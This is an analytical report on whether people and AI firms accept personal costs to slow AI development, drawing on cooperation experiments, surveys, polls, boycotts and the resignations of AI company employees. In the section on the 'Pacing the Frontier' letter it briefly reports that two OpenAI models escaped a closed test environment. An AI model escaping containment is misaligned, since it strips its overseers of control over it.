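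If all ten students buy 15 chips, each spends €6, gets €7.50 back and avoids the loss. A student who then buys one chip fewer saves €1 and loses €15. So a selfish person who expects the others to buy 15 chips will buy 15 too. Eight of the ten groups avoided the loss, and in each of the two that failed, one member had bought far fewer chips than pledged. When the students knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it.

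Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Twenty groups played under this condition, and half of them didn't know the size of the loss either. Sixteen groups bought so few chips that the loss was certain, and the other four had at least an 80% chance of it. All twenty suffered the loss. The ten groups that knew the size of the loss pledged about 158 chips on average but bought 77.

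The reason is that an extra chip returned less to its buyer than it cost. Once a group had passed 100 chips, each extra one lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That was worth 15 cents to the buyer, who also got the usual 5 cents back. A €1 chip therefore returned 20 cents to its buyer and €1.80 to the other nine students combined. A selfish student would not buy it. A student who gave the others' gains a weight of *w* would buy it only if 0.20 + 1.80*w* was greater than 1, which means a weight of more than 44%. When the threshold was known, even a selfish student would pay if confident that the others would too.

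In a follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied how uncertain the threshold was. Their theory predicted that cooperation would fail when the range of possible thresholds was wider than 15.8 chips, because an expensive chip would then return less than its price to the buyer. There were ten groups in each version:

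| Possible threshold | Return to the buyer on a €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **150** | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 8 | 98% |
| **145 to 155** | €1.55 | 4 | 80% |
| **140 to 160** | €0.80 | 0 | 55% |
| **135 to 165** | €0.55 | 0 | 46% |
| **100 to 200** | €0.20 | 0 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. Five chips of extra uncertainty on each side were then enough to ruin cooperation. The results in the top and bottom rows match those from 2012 exactly, so they probably come from the same groups and aren't a replication. But a separate experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, found much the same. All its groups succeeded when they knew the threshold. Uncertainty generally made things worse, especially when players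 didn't know how likely each possible threshold was. Groups did better when there were early signs that others would contribute.

AI developers are in that last position, since nobody knows at what level of capability a system becomes catastrophically dangerous, or how likely each level is. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do know where the safety threshold lies, so the model probably makes a truce based on shared fear look more stable than it would be. But there are only a few leading developers, and if one of them can cut the risk substantially by holding back, its position is more like that of a student in the 145-to-155 game, who got back more than the chip cost. Better tests for dangerous capabilities could both show firms when to stop and make stopping in each firm's own interest.

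### Why goodwill fades and what keeps it going

Many social dilemmas have no threshold at which losses suddenly jump. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes one example, the standard public-goods game, in which the experimenter doubles whatever the players donate and divides it equally among them. In a group of four, a donor gets back 50 cents of every euro donated, so each player earns the most by giving nothing. People commonly give something at first anyway, then give less and less in later rounds.

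Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr offered an explanation in 2001. They asked each player how much he or she would give for every average amount the others might give. Many were conditional cooperators, who would give more when the others gave more. A sizeable minority would give nothing, whatever the others did.

An example shows how contributions in such a group can collapse. Suppose that seven of ten players each give €10 in the first round and afterwards match the average of what the other nine gave in the previous round, while the remaining three never give anything. Each of the seven sees an average of €6.67 and gives that in the second round, then €4.44 in the third, and less than €1 by the seventh. Three free riders are enough to cause this decline, even though the other seven have not become more selfish and are only refusing to give more than their share.

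The race experiment fits this account fairly well, since the rival's last move best predicted a player's next one. Fernández Domingos and Han liken their players to people who copy their partner's last move in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In an industry of conditional cooperators, one company that speeds up can do more harm than its own release would cause, because its rivals may speed up in response.

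Fehr and Gächter then let players see what each member had contributed and pay to reduce any member's earnings. Contributions fell over time without punishment, but rose or stayed high when players could punish. Players paid to punish even when they would never meet the same people again, so they could not have been hoping to profit from a free rider's better behaviour.

In a group of four, a player who keeps €20 instead of donating it gains €10. If every €1 spent on punishment takes €3 from its target, the other three can wipe out his gain for only about €1.11 each. The threat of this gives him a selfish reason to donate. But each of the three would be better off leaving the punishment to the other two, so those who punish make a small sacrifice for the group, and they may do it as much from anger as from goodwill.

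If firms can punish a rival only by racing too, they would hurt the public as well as the rival. Fudenberg and Koh's firms enforce their truce this way, and among conditional cooperators it could set off the kind of collapse in the example. Irwin reviews this research in *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas* and recommends letting cooperators punish defectors without withdrawing their own cooperation, and giving people better and faster public information about who is cooperating. For AI companies, the first might mean penalties that they agree on in advance, and the second might mean inspectors who publish what they find.

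### When the losses fall on later groups

In the experiments described so far, the players who paid for restraint also stood to gain from it. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Oliver Hauser, David Rand and colleagues tested whether people would show restraint when only others would benefit. Five people playing online divided up 100 units, and if they took too much, nothing would be left for later groups (Harvard Gazette, 2014). The later groups had no say in the decision and could not repay the earlier players. Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles a company deciding whether to put the public at risk.

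The players preserved the resource only when they voted on how much to take. Suppose that the resource has 100 units and recovers if a group leaves half of it, and that three players want to take 10 units each while the other two want 20 each. If each player decides alone, they take 70 units and ruin the resource. If the majority sets the same limit for everyone, they take 50 and it survives. A selfish player would vote to take more, so the result suggests that most players cared enough about strangers to give up some money for them. Without a binding vote, though, a minority could still take enough to ruin the resource for those strangers.

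Voting also reassured the conditional cooperators. Taking less is pointless if somebody else takes the rest, but a vote for restraint limits the voter only if it passes, and then it limits everyone else too. In a blog post, Bownds (2014) quotes the researchers' conclusion that voting works only if it is binding on everyone involved. A pause that only willing AI companies accept would not meet that condition.

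*The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020) reports a later game of the same kind, in which the current group paid all the costs and only later groups benefited. Without punishment, groups seldom gave enough. Letting members punish one another helped, but only partly. Punishment often works better when the punishers share the benefit, as they did in Fehr and Gächter's games. The later groups, who stood to lose, could not punish anyone because they had not yet played.

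In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) gave some players a 50% chance of inheriting the resource themselves. This made them more cooperative, unless they were also listening to recordings of people chatting. The researchers suggest that the voices made the group seem larger and any one person's chance of benefiting seem smaller. The finding suggests that a personal stake can strengthen concern for strangers, though the exception shows that such effects can be fragile.

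An easier method is to give absent people a representative. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* describes an experiment by Kamijo and colleagues in which one member of each group of three acted as a deputy for future generations. These groups made more sustainable choices. Although the deputy was only playing a part, this brought the interests of absent people into the discussion.

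### How far small stakes carry over to firms

The bonus in the race experiment was capped at £5, and the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment were trying to avoid a loss of about €15. An AI company may give up billions of dollars by waiting.

Some of the results don't depend on the size of the stakes. If every sum in the uncertain-threshold game were a billion times larger, an expensive chip would still return only a fifth of its cost to the buyer. A profit-seeking firm would have the same reason to refuse it as a selfish student, and would probably be more used to making such calculations. The arithmetic of conditional cooperation is also the same at any scale, provided that firms do match one another.

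The generosity is less likely to carry over. In the game with the widest range of thresholds, 36% of the students bought exactly ten chips, the number they could get for 10 cents each, and only two of the 100 bought all twenty. This is partly because expensive chips did little good in groups that never reached 100. But we would also expect it from people who will help others when it costs them €1 but not when it costs €11. Games played for a few euros can't show how many of them would give up a fortune.

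Firms also differ from these players in ways unrelated to money. The players were mostly students and online volunteers who each decided alone, whereas an executive answers to investors and may have got the job by being keener to win than other people. That makes restraint less likely than in the laboratory. Other differences make it more likely. Barrett and Dannenberg's students were anonymous and played for real only once, while AI companies deal with one another for years and have reputations to protect. Employees who object can also argue with their managers or leave.

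The players had another advantage over executives because the experimenters told them the odds. The students with the uncertain threshold knew that it lay between 100 and 200 chips, with every number equally likely. They could not persuade themselves that the danger was imaginary, but their groups still bought fewer than 80 chips on average.

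## Surveys and choice experiments with the public and with users

Players in laboratory games spend real money to avoid made-up disasters. Surveys cover real products and policies, but respondents can approve of a sacrifice without making it. A few researchers have avoided this problem by paying people to stop or start using real products.

### Self-driving cars that sacrifice their passengers

Suppose a self-driving car is about to hit ten pedestrians and can avoid them only by swerving and killing its own passenger. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, put dilemmas like this to Americans in six online surveys. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. In the second, average approval of the sacrifice was 23% when it would save one pedestrian, and rose with the number saved.

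People were less willing to buy such a car themselves. In the third survey, 259 people rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protects its passengers, but 19 for one that would sacrifice the buyer and a family member to save more people. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. Sacrificing the passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points when they judged its morality, 50 when they considered it for other people's cars, and 33 when they considered it for a car they would buy themselves.

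Bonnefon and his colleagues call this a social dilemma, and simple arithmetic supports them. For someone equally likely to be any of the eleven people in the example, a rule that every car must minimise deaths cuts the chance of dying in such a crash from 10 in 11 to 1 in 11, so even an egoist should vote for it. But participants' average agreement with enforcing the sacrifice by law stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, and their median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without regulation and 21 with it. One likely reason is that the question about regulated cars asked people to imagine themselves inside the car, sometimes with their child, rather than on the road in front of it.

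The researchers worried that such a rule could discourage people from buying self-driving cars and so cause more deaths than it prevented. Crashes that force this choice are rare, while self-driving cars might prevent up to 90% of all accidents.

Others have read the evidence more favourably. According to *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), participants who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the car that minimises deaths, and most people do drive alone. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, tested people in a virtual car and found that they generally spared as many lives as possible, including in a situation involving self-sacrifice. But the deaths were simulated, and how people drive doesn't show what they will buy. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption*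 (2018) raises the more basic objection that surveys like these may not adequately reflect real situations, which applies to favourable and selfish answers alike.

### How bad people think extinction would be

The ten pedestrians are already alive, but concern for humanity might also cover people who have not been born. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested whether it does, using a thought experiment by Parfit with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Nearly everyone agrees that this order runs from best to worst. The researchers asked participants who agreed which difference was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80% dying or that between 80% and 100% dying.

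Somebody who counts only deaths should pick the first difference, which is four times as large. Somebody who cares a great deal about future generations should pick the second, because people can recover from the loss of 80% but not from extinction. The table shows the share who picked the second, under different versions of the question:

| | British public | American public | Oxford students | People working on extinction risk |
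|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No prompt** | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| **The victims are zebras** | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| **People become sterile instead of dying** | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| **Reminder to consider the long term** | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| **Survivors' descendants enjoy a utopia** | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The last column covers 71 people recruited through effective altruist networks who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

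Without a prompt, most people give the answer implied by the person-affecting view, on which Bostrom bases his thresholds for a risky launch. But they don't hold that view firmly, since a few sentences about the long term roughly doubled the share who disagreed with it. Schubert and colleagues think people concentrate on the victims' suffering and forget the future unless something reminds them. The results for zebras and sterility fit this explanation, although the increase for sterility was not statistically significant among Americans. The reminder is weaker evidence, because people told in bold type to consider the long-term consequences could also guess which answer the researchers hoped for.

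The utopia version had the largest effect. The better people expect the future to be, the worse they think it would be to lose it, which is awkward for anyone who justifies haste by promising a marvellous future.

In a separate survey of 183 Americans, however, 78% called extinction bad, and on average respondents felt strongly that somebody should prevent it.

### Polls on slowing or banning advanced AI

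Americans have told pollsters for years that they want AI development to slow down. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) lists an August 2023 poll in which 72% of voters preferred slower development and a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66% of Americans agreed that development needs to slow.

Three recent polls give more detail. The newest is an AP-NORC poll of American adults, which the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported in October 2026. The other two come from organisations that argue for a position on AI. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025, who first read a short description of terms such as "superhuman AI". AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026)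 reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters from online opt-in panels, conducted on 10 and 11 June 2026.

| Poll | What people agreed with or chose | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **AP-NORC, 2026** | AI is developing "too fast" | 64% |
| **Future of Life Institute, 2025** | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever | 64% |
| **Future of Life Institute, 2025** | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% |
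| **AI Policy Institute, 2026** | No AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | 82% |
| **AI Policy Institute, 2026** | A ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, over no regulation | 63% |
| **AI Policy Institute, 2026** | The same ban, over mandatory safety standards | 21% |

The last three rows show answers from the same people. More than four in five agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can control it, but only about one in five chose a ban when they could choose safety standards instead. The two proposals differ, since "more powerful than today's" covers many systems that are not smarter than humans, but most of the gap probably comes from the format. It is easy to agree with a statement when the only other option is to reject it, and choosing between two policies makes people think about which they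 would prefer. Most Americans seem to want safety rules, and would take a ban if the only alternative were no rules.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026, found that people wanted AI development to slow down, though very few wanted to stop it altogether. But most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. These wishes are compatible only if China slows down as well, or is so far behind that the United States could slow down and still stay ahead. A voter who holds both is in much the same position as a company that will pause only if its rivals do.

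Findings about particular groups deserve less trust. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more worried than people over 60. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. The polls asked different questions, which may explain some of the discrepancy but doesn't obviously explain a complete reversal.

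### The missing trade-off

These polls don't ask people to give anything up. The closest is the 2025 Axios Harris poll described in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). In that poll, 77% said companies should get AI right even if this means slower progress. But "slower progress" isn't a loss to anyone in particular, and it might mean anything from a later phone upgrade to a later cancer drug.

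A proper test would state what respondents would have to give up. It might ask whether they would wait five more years for a treatment for their own illness, or pay $500 a year more in taxes, if this cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. No sound survey appears to have done this, so Haggstrom's guess about how little risk people would accept for a very long life remains untested. Jones's figure of $100,000 for avoiding a 1% risk of death doesn't help either, because he calculated it without asking anyone what they would pay.

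The Covid pandemic offers some evidence from behaviour. Jones estimates that the United States effectively spent about 4% of national income, through reduced economic activity, to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. That is less than $4,000 per person, whereas avoiding the whole risk would have been worth $30,000 at the value he assigns to a life. This shows that a country will accept a noticeable loss of income for safety. It is weaker evidence of altruism, because people were protecting themselves and their parents as well as strangers, and governments ordered much of the sacrifice.

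### Paying for everyone to leave

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment with more than 1,000 American college students that measured both sides of a social dilemma in money. Users of TikTok and Instagram first said how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. They then said how much they would need if all the other participants at their university had been offered money to leave. Finally, they said what it would be worth to them to have every participant's account deactivated, including their own. Their answers could determine what they were paid and whether they lost their accounts, so they had a reason to be honest.

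| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| **Average payment needed to leave alone** | $55 | $47 |
| **Average payment needed to leave after the others** | $39 | $37 |
| **Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave** | $24 | $6 |
| **Share of users who would pay for everyone to leave** | 60% | 46% |

The average user in the sample would demand $55 to leave TikTok while others stay, but would pay $24 to have it shut down for everyone on campus. These answers are consistent because they compare using TikTok with different alternatives. If life without TikTok on campus is valued at $0, life with it is worth −$24 to her, whether or not she likes the videos. If she leaves and the others stay, she misses the jokes and the invitations and ends up $55 lower, at −$79. She therefore stays on TikTok, even though she would be better off if everyone left.

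The second row of the table shows that the average student would have wanted $39 to leave the app even after the others had gone, perhaps partly because friends at other universities would still be using it. This makes the students' situation closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to a stag hunt. A student who had promised to leave along with everyone else would be tempted to come back, so a voluntary agreement to leave would need enforcing.

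There are reasons to be careful with the exact figures. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people who are willing to switch off an app may like it less than others do. Participants also put the chance that the mass deactivation of Instagram would happen at about 45%, but those who thought it more likely favoured it even more strongly. In the same experiment with map apps, users on average wanted to keep the apps for everyone, so the social media result is not merely a product of how the questions were asked.

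### Parents who buy AI and want it banned

The value of an AI chatbot to one person might depend on whether others use it, as with TikTok, or it might not, as with a map. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, studied teenagers' schoolwork, where one would expect others' use to matter. They asked parents how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child. If a parent's figure was higher than a randomly drawn bonus, the family could get the subscription, and otherwise they could get the money. This gave parents a reason to answer truthfully.

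In the main experiment, with 993 American parents, willingness to pay rose by $1.83 for every ten percentage points of other teenagers in their state who used AI. Going from 20% to 80% therefore added about $11, or more than 60%.

The researchers also gave roughly half the parents a description of a field experiment in which students with unrestricted access to AI later scored nearly 20% worse on quantitative reasoning when they had to work without it. Before reading it, these parents on average expected AI to improve such skills, but afterwards they expected it to damage them. Their willingness to pay hardly changed, but 57% would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of parents who had not read about the experiment.

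The warning changed what parents wanted for all children without changing what they would buy for their own. One parent said they let their teenager use AI because they "don't want them to fall behind their peers". This evidence suggests that a warning label would do little to reduce sales of an AI product that people buy to keep up with others, though it might win votes for a rule.

The evidence for this trap is weaker than in the social media experiment, because parents only said that they favoured a ban, while the students committed money to a mass exit. About half of the people who tried the comprehension question failed it and could not continue. In a second experiment that left out AI's short-term benefits, the warning reduced demand somewhat more. Support for a ban is also not evidence of concern for humanity. A parent who wants AI out of schools may only want to protect her own child's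 mind without damaging the child's marks, and a rule that binds all the other families lets her do both.

### Boycotts and everyday use

Users sometimes act on their principles. In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified projects, hours after the government moved to blacklist Anthropic for refusing to allow unrestricted use of its AI. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to leave ChatGPT. According to Mint's *Mass exodus looms for OpenAI as 2.5 million users vow to boycott*, removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% the day after the announcement, and American downloads of Claude rose by 51%.

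The organisers claimed 2.5 million supporters, but KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) explains that this figure included people who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or had shared the news on social media. Even if all 2.5 million had left, ChatGPT would have lost fewer than 3 in every 1,000 of its 900 million weekly users. By June, it had set a growth record, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). ChatGPT might have grown faster without the boycott, but there is no sign of lasting damage.

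Supporters of the boycott also gave up little. The campaign's website recommended Claude, Gemini and several open-source chatbots, so a user could protest and switch to a similar product within minutes. The boycott may still influence companies, since a firm that fears losing customers to a more scrupulous rival has a selfish reason to behave well. But while this gives companies a reason to avoid a particular contract, it doesn't give them a reason to build AI more slowly, because customers who switch AI companies still want good AI.

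Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that people are using AI more and liking it less. They can mean what they tell pollsters and still use it. Somebody who gives up ChatGPT loses all of its benefit to her but barely reduces the risk, because she is one of its 900 million weekly users. If a law slowed down every company, she would lose some of the benefit and get a real reduction in risk. She can therefore use the product every day and vote to restrict it without contradicting herself, just as a driver can want a lower speed limit on a road where she keeps up with the traffic.

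This explanation is easy to misuse because it could excuse almost any gap between what people say and what they do. The choices that students made about money in Bursztyn's study supported it, but nobody seems to have asked ChatGPT's users how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone to use a less capable model. Support for slowing AI might survive such a test, or it might fall once people saw what they would personally lose, as support for self-sacrificing cars did when participants imagined their own child as a passenger.

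## What employees of AI companies have given up

Employees of AI companies who act on their belief that AI is moving too fast can lose a salary, a career and shares worth more than most people earn in a lifetime. Their cases are a better test than opinion polls of whether concern for others can outweigh self-interest, because people lose nothing by telling a pollster the same opinion. For each case, we can ask what the person gave up and gained, whether someone who cared only about money or career would have done the same, and whether the act changed anything.

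### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent about three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and moved from training models to safety research a week before he left.

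In a thread on X, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He also tried to explain why people would build something they thought could kill everyone. Many people at OpenAI, he wrote, had not really taken in the danger. People at Anthropic had, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build it first. He was hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

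He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had never seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners.

Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before any of their shares become theirs to keep. Coxon left two months before that point. If he had stayed, he would have received his first shares around early November, shortly before Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Nobody has published the size of his grant, but Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) reports that most of his former colleagues had just become multimillionaires.

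He did keep his shares in OpenAI. At Stanford University in November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked him why he hadn't given them up. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" and added, "I like money, bro", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. A few days later, after people had mocked him online, he promised to donate everything the shares earned to AI safety organisations, as The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports. The promise is weaker evidence of his motives than the resignation, because he made it under public pressure and hasn't yet had to keep it. He has never disclosed the size of his stake. If it is large, he could afford to lose the Anthropic shares more easily than most of his colleagues.

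Still, if Coxon had cared only about money, he would have waited two months before resigning. A desire for fame might explain why he left when he did, but he had little reason to expect it. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", his post got about a million views. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days, and he said the response surprised him. Giving up the shares helped make him believable, since he could tell Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, but this benefited his cause more than it benefited him.

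His colleagues mostly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He thought the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He said companies kept building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered the Associated Press's requests for comment, Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

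The effect of Coxon's resignation is harder to judge. Amodei published his call for slower development four days later, but he had already signed a letter on the subject in July. The effect was clearer in politics. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Robert O'Callahan later resigned from Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, treats Coxon's resignation as a tipping point, though he also quotes the pollster David Shor, who still ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters.

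Some of this attention was luck. Jan Leike made a similar complaint in his post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon's post spread because the public had meanwhile turned against data centres, and perhaps because people find a claim more plausible the more often they see it. A false warning can spread this way as easily as a true one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show that he is right.

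### Daniel Kokotajlo and Geoffrey Hinton

Coxon lost shares that he had not yet earned, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, risked shares that had already vested. When he left in April 2024, OpenAI asked him to sign exit papers promising never to criticise the company or reveal that he had made the promise. He refused, although he stood to lose his vested shares, which The New York Times valued at about $1.7 million and which he said made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

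Kokotajlo lost nothing in the end. Vox published the terms in May 2024, and Altman said he was embarrassed by them and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Within days, the company dropped the threat and released most former employees from their promises. But to judge Kokotajlo's motives, we need to know what he expected when he refused. Even if he had thought there was a one-in-four chance that OpenAI would back down, his expected loss would still have been about $1.3 million. In return he got only the freedom to criticise a former employer, which is worth very little to someone who cares only about money.

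Kokotajlo's refusal also did more to change a company's behaviour than most resignations have. OpenAI could replace him, but his replacement couldn't tell the public what he had seen. Silence was worth $1.7 million to him under the old terms, and now that they are gone, the next critic needs much less courage. He has since used his freedom to speak, most recently as a witness at a Senate hearing on rogue AI.

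Geoffrey Hinton gave up much less when he left Google in May 2023. He was 75, had sold a company to Google for $44 million about a decade earlier, and said he was getting too old for detailed technical work. Narrow self-interest could explain his retirement, but it explains his subsequent warnings less well. He told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and scientists seldom gain by saying that. He said he consoled himself with the excuse that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

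Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, and Lichtenberg reports that Hinton put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%. He was careful to add that Google had acted responsibly. Although he had sacrificed little, his warning remained a reference point for years because he had helped to invent the methods he was warning about. How much people give up helps us judge their motives, but not predict how much they will achieve.

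### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. They said they might follow him to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all. Altman was back in charge within five days of his dismissal.

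At first sight this looks like the opposite of Coxon's choice. The board had a legal duty to humanity rather than to investors, and nearly all the staff threatened to destroy the company if the board's decision stood. There are three common explanations.

Some employees were loyal to Altman, who had hired many of them and led the company through its success with ChatGPT. Money is another explanation, because OpenAI was about to let employees sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the figure from earlier that year, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Employees may also have distrusted the board, which never told them exactly what Altman had done wrong. In their letter, they called the directors incompetent and complained that the directors had said it "would be consistent with the mission" to let the company be destroyed.

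Any one of the three motives would have been enough reason to sign, so we can't tell from the signatures which mattered most. Distrust must have moved at least some people who cared about safety. Leike, who resigned over safety six months later, said publicly at the time that the board should go. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to dismiss Altman and then signed the letter. But somebody who cared only about the share sale would also have signed, so the letter is no evidence that the staff put the common good first. It also doesn't show that they knowingly chose money over humanity's safety, because the board had given them no evidence that the two conflicted.

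The employees also gave up little by signing. Microsoft had promised to match their pay, and once several hundred colleagues had signed, not signing was probably more awkward than signing. Business Insider later reported that many employees did not want to work at Microsoft, and that one called the threat a bluff.

The bluff worked because OpenAI could replace one researcher who left over safety, but not 700 people at once. Employees who wanted restraint could use the same method. Each could promise to resign over a particular launch only if, say, half of their colleagues promised too. Nobody would then risk leaving alone, and the company could not solve the problem by hiring a few replacements. Like the binding votes in the experiments on later generations, this would reassure people who are willing to make a sacrifice as long as others do. No AI company's staff appear to have tried it publicly.

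### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, employees of several AI companies signed a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment. Lichtenberg counts more than 1,100 signatures and Nolan more than 1,300. The signatories included Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*.

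The letter argued that society may need the option to buy time to deal with new risks, develop safeguards and strengthen oversight, and that competitive pressure makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. It asked for the ability to slow down, so people could sign it while disagreeing about when, or whether, to use that ability.

In the two-firm table, a firm that holds back alone falls from 1 point to 0. A firm that only asks for joint restraint keeps its 1 point if the request fails and gets 3 if it succeeds, so even a firm interested only in profit would have reason to ask.

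Signing costs individual employees little too. Suppose an engineer has $5 million in unvested shares, and an industry-wide slowdown would cut their value by a fifth, or $1 million. If her signature raises the chance of a slowdown by one in a thousand, a generous estimate, signing costs her $1,000 on average. Resigning would cost her the full $5 million. She also has little reason to worry about her career, because her own chief scientist signed.

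The letter still has some value. If the race is a stag hunt, it helps companies to learn that senior people at their rivals want the same thing, but if it is a prisoner's dilemma, signatures without enforcement won't be enough. In response to Coxon's resignation, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen argued that calls for companies to slow down voluntarily are not enough. The letter partly answers that complaint by asking a government for help. The signatories will face a better test when they have to support or oppose a specific rule that would delay their own company's next model.

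### Staying to make a company safer

Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree about the danger, yet one left Anthropic and the other stayed. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) describes leaving and staying as two responses to the same trap, in which nobody thinks they can stop alone because the least worried company would then take the lead.

There is a good case for staying. Safety researchers need access to the most advanced models, which are inside the companies. An employee can also object before a launch, while an outsider usually finds out afterwards. And if all the worried people leave, less worried people will make the decisions. Even Coxon told his Stanford audience that he wasn't sure leaving had been right, because he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and he didn't rule out going back.

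The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), argued that managers listen to complaints more carefully when the people complaining could leave. Coxon made a similar claim about AI companies. He said that they give only "lip service" to slowing down, to prevent a mass exodus of staff. If he is right about their motives, this is an argument for worried employees to stay for now, because they can no longer threaten to leave once they have left, but the threat works only if their employer believes they would really go.

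Critics reply that staying also pays best. Someone with millions of dollars in unvested shares has a strong motive to believe she is doing good where she is, and she can keep believing it as the danger grows. Her work may also speed up the AI race. If she makes a model reliable enough to sell, her employer earns more and can build the next one sooner. A respected safety team also reassures customers and regulators, whether or not it can stop a launch.

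Employees may also be unable to speak freely. Mowshowitz writes that companies discourage current employees from discussing extinction, mostly through social pressure, but sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. Hubinger and Marks show that some senior people there can say alarming things in public and keep their jobs. It is less clear whether a junior engineer could do the same.

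The effect of leaving depends largely on the job. O'Callahan was making AI chips faster and cheaper, so his departure withdrew labour from the AI race. When a safety researcher leaves, the company loses some of its safety work while its other teams carry on. In either case, a replacement may soon undo most of the effect, unless the person is very hard to replace or the departure influences others.

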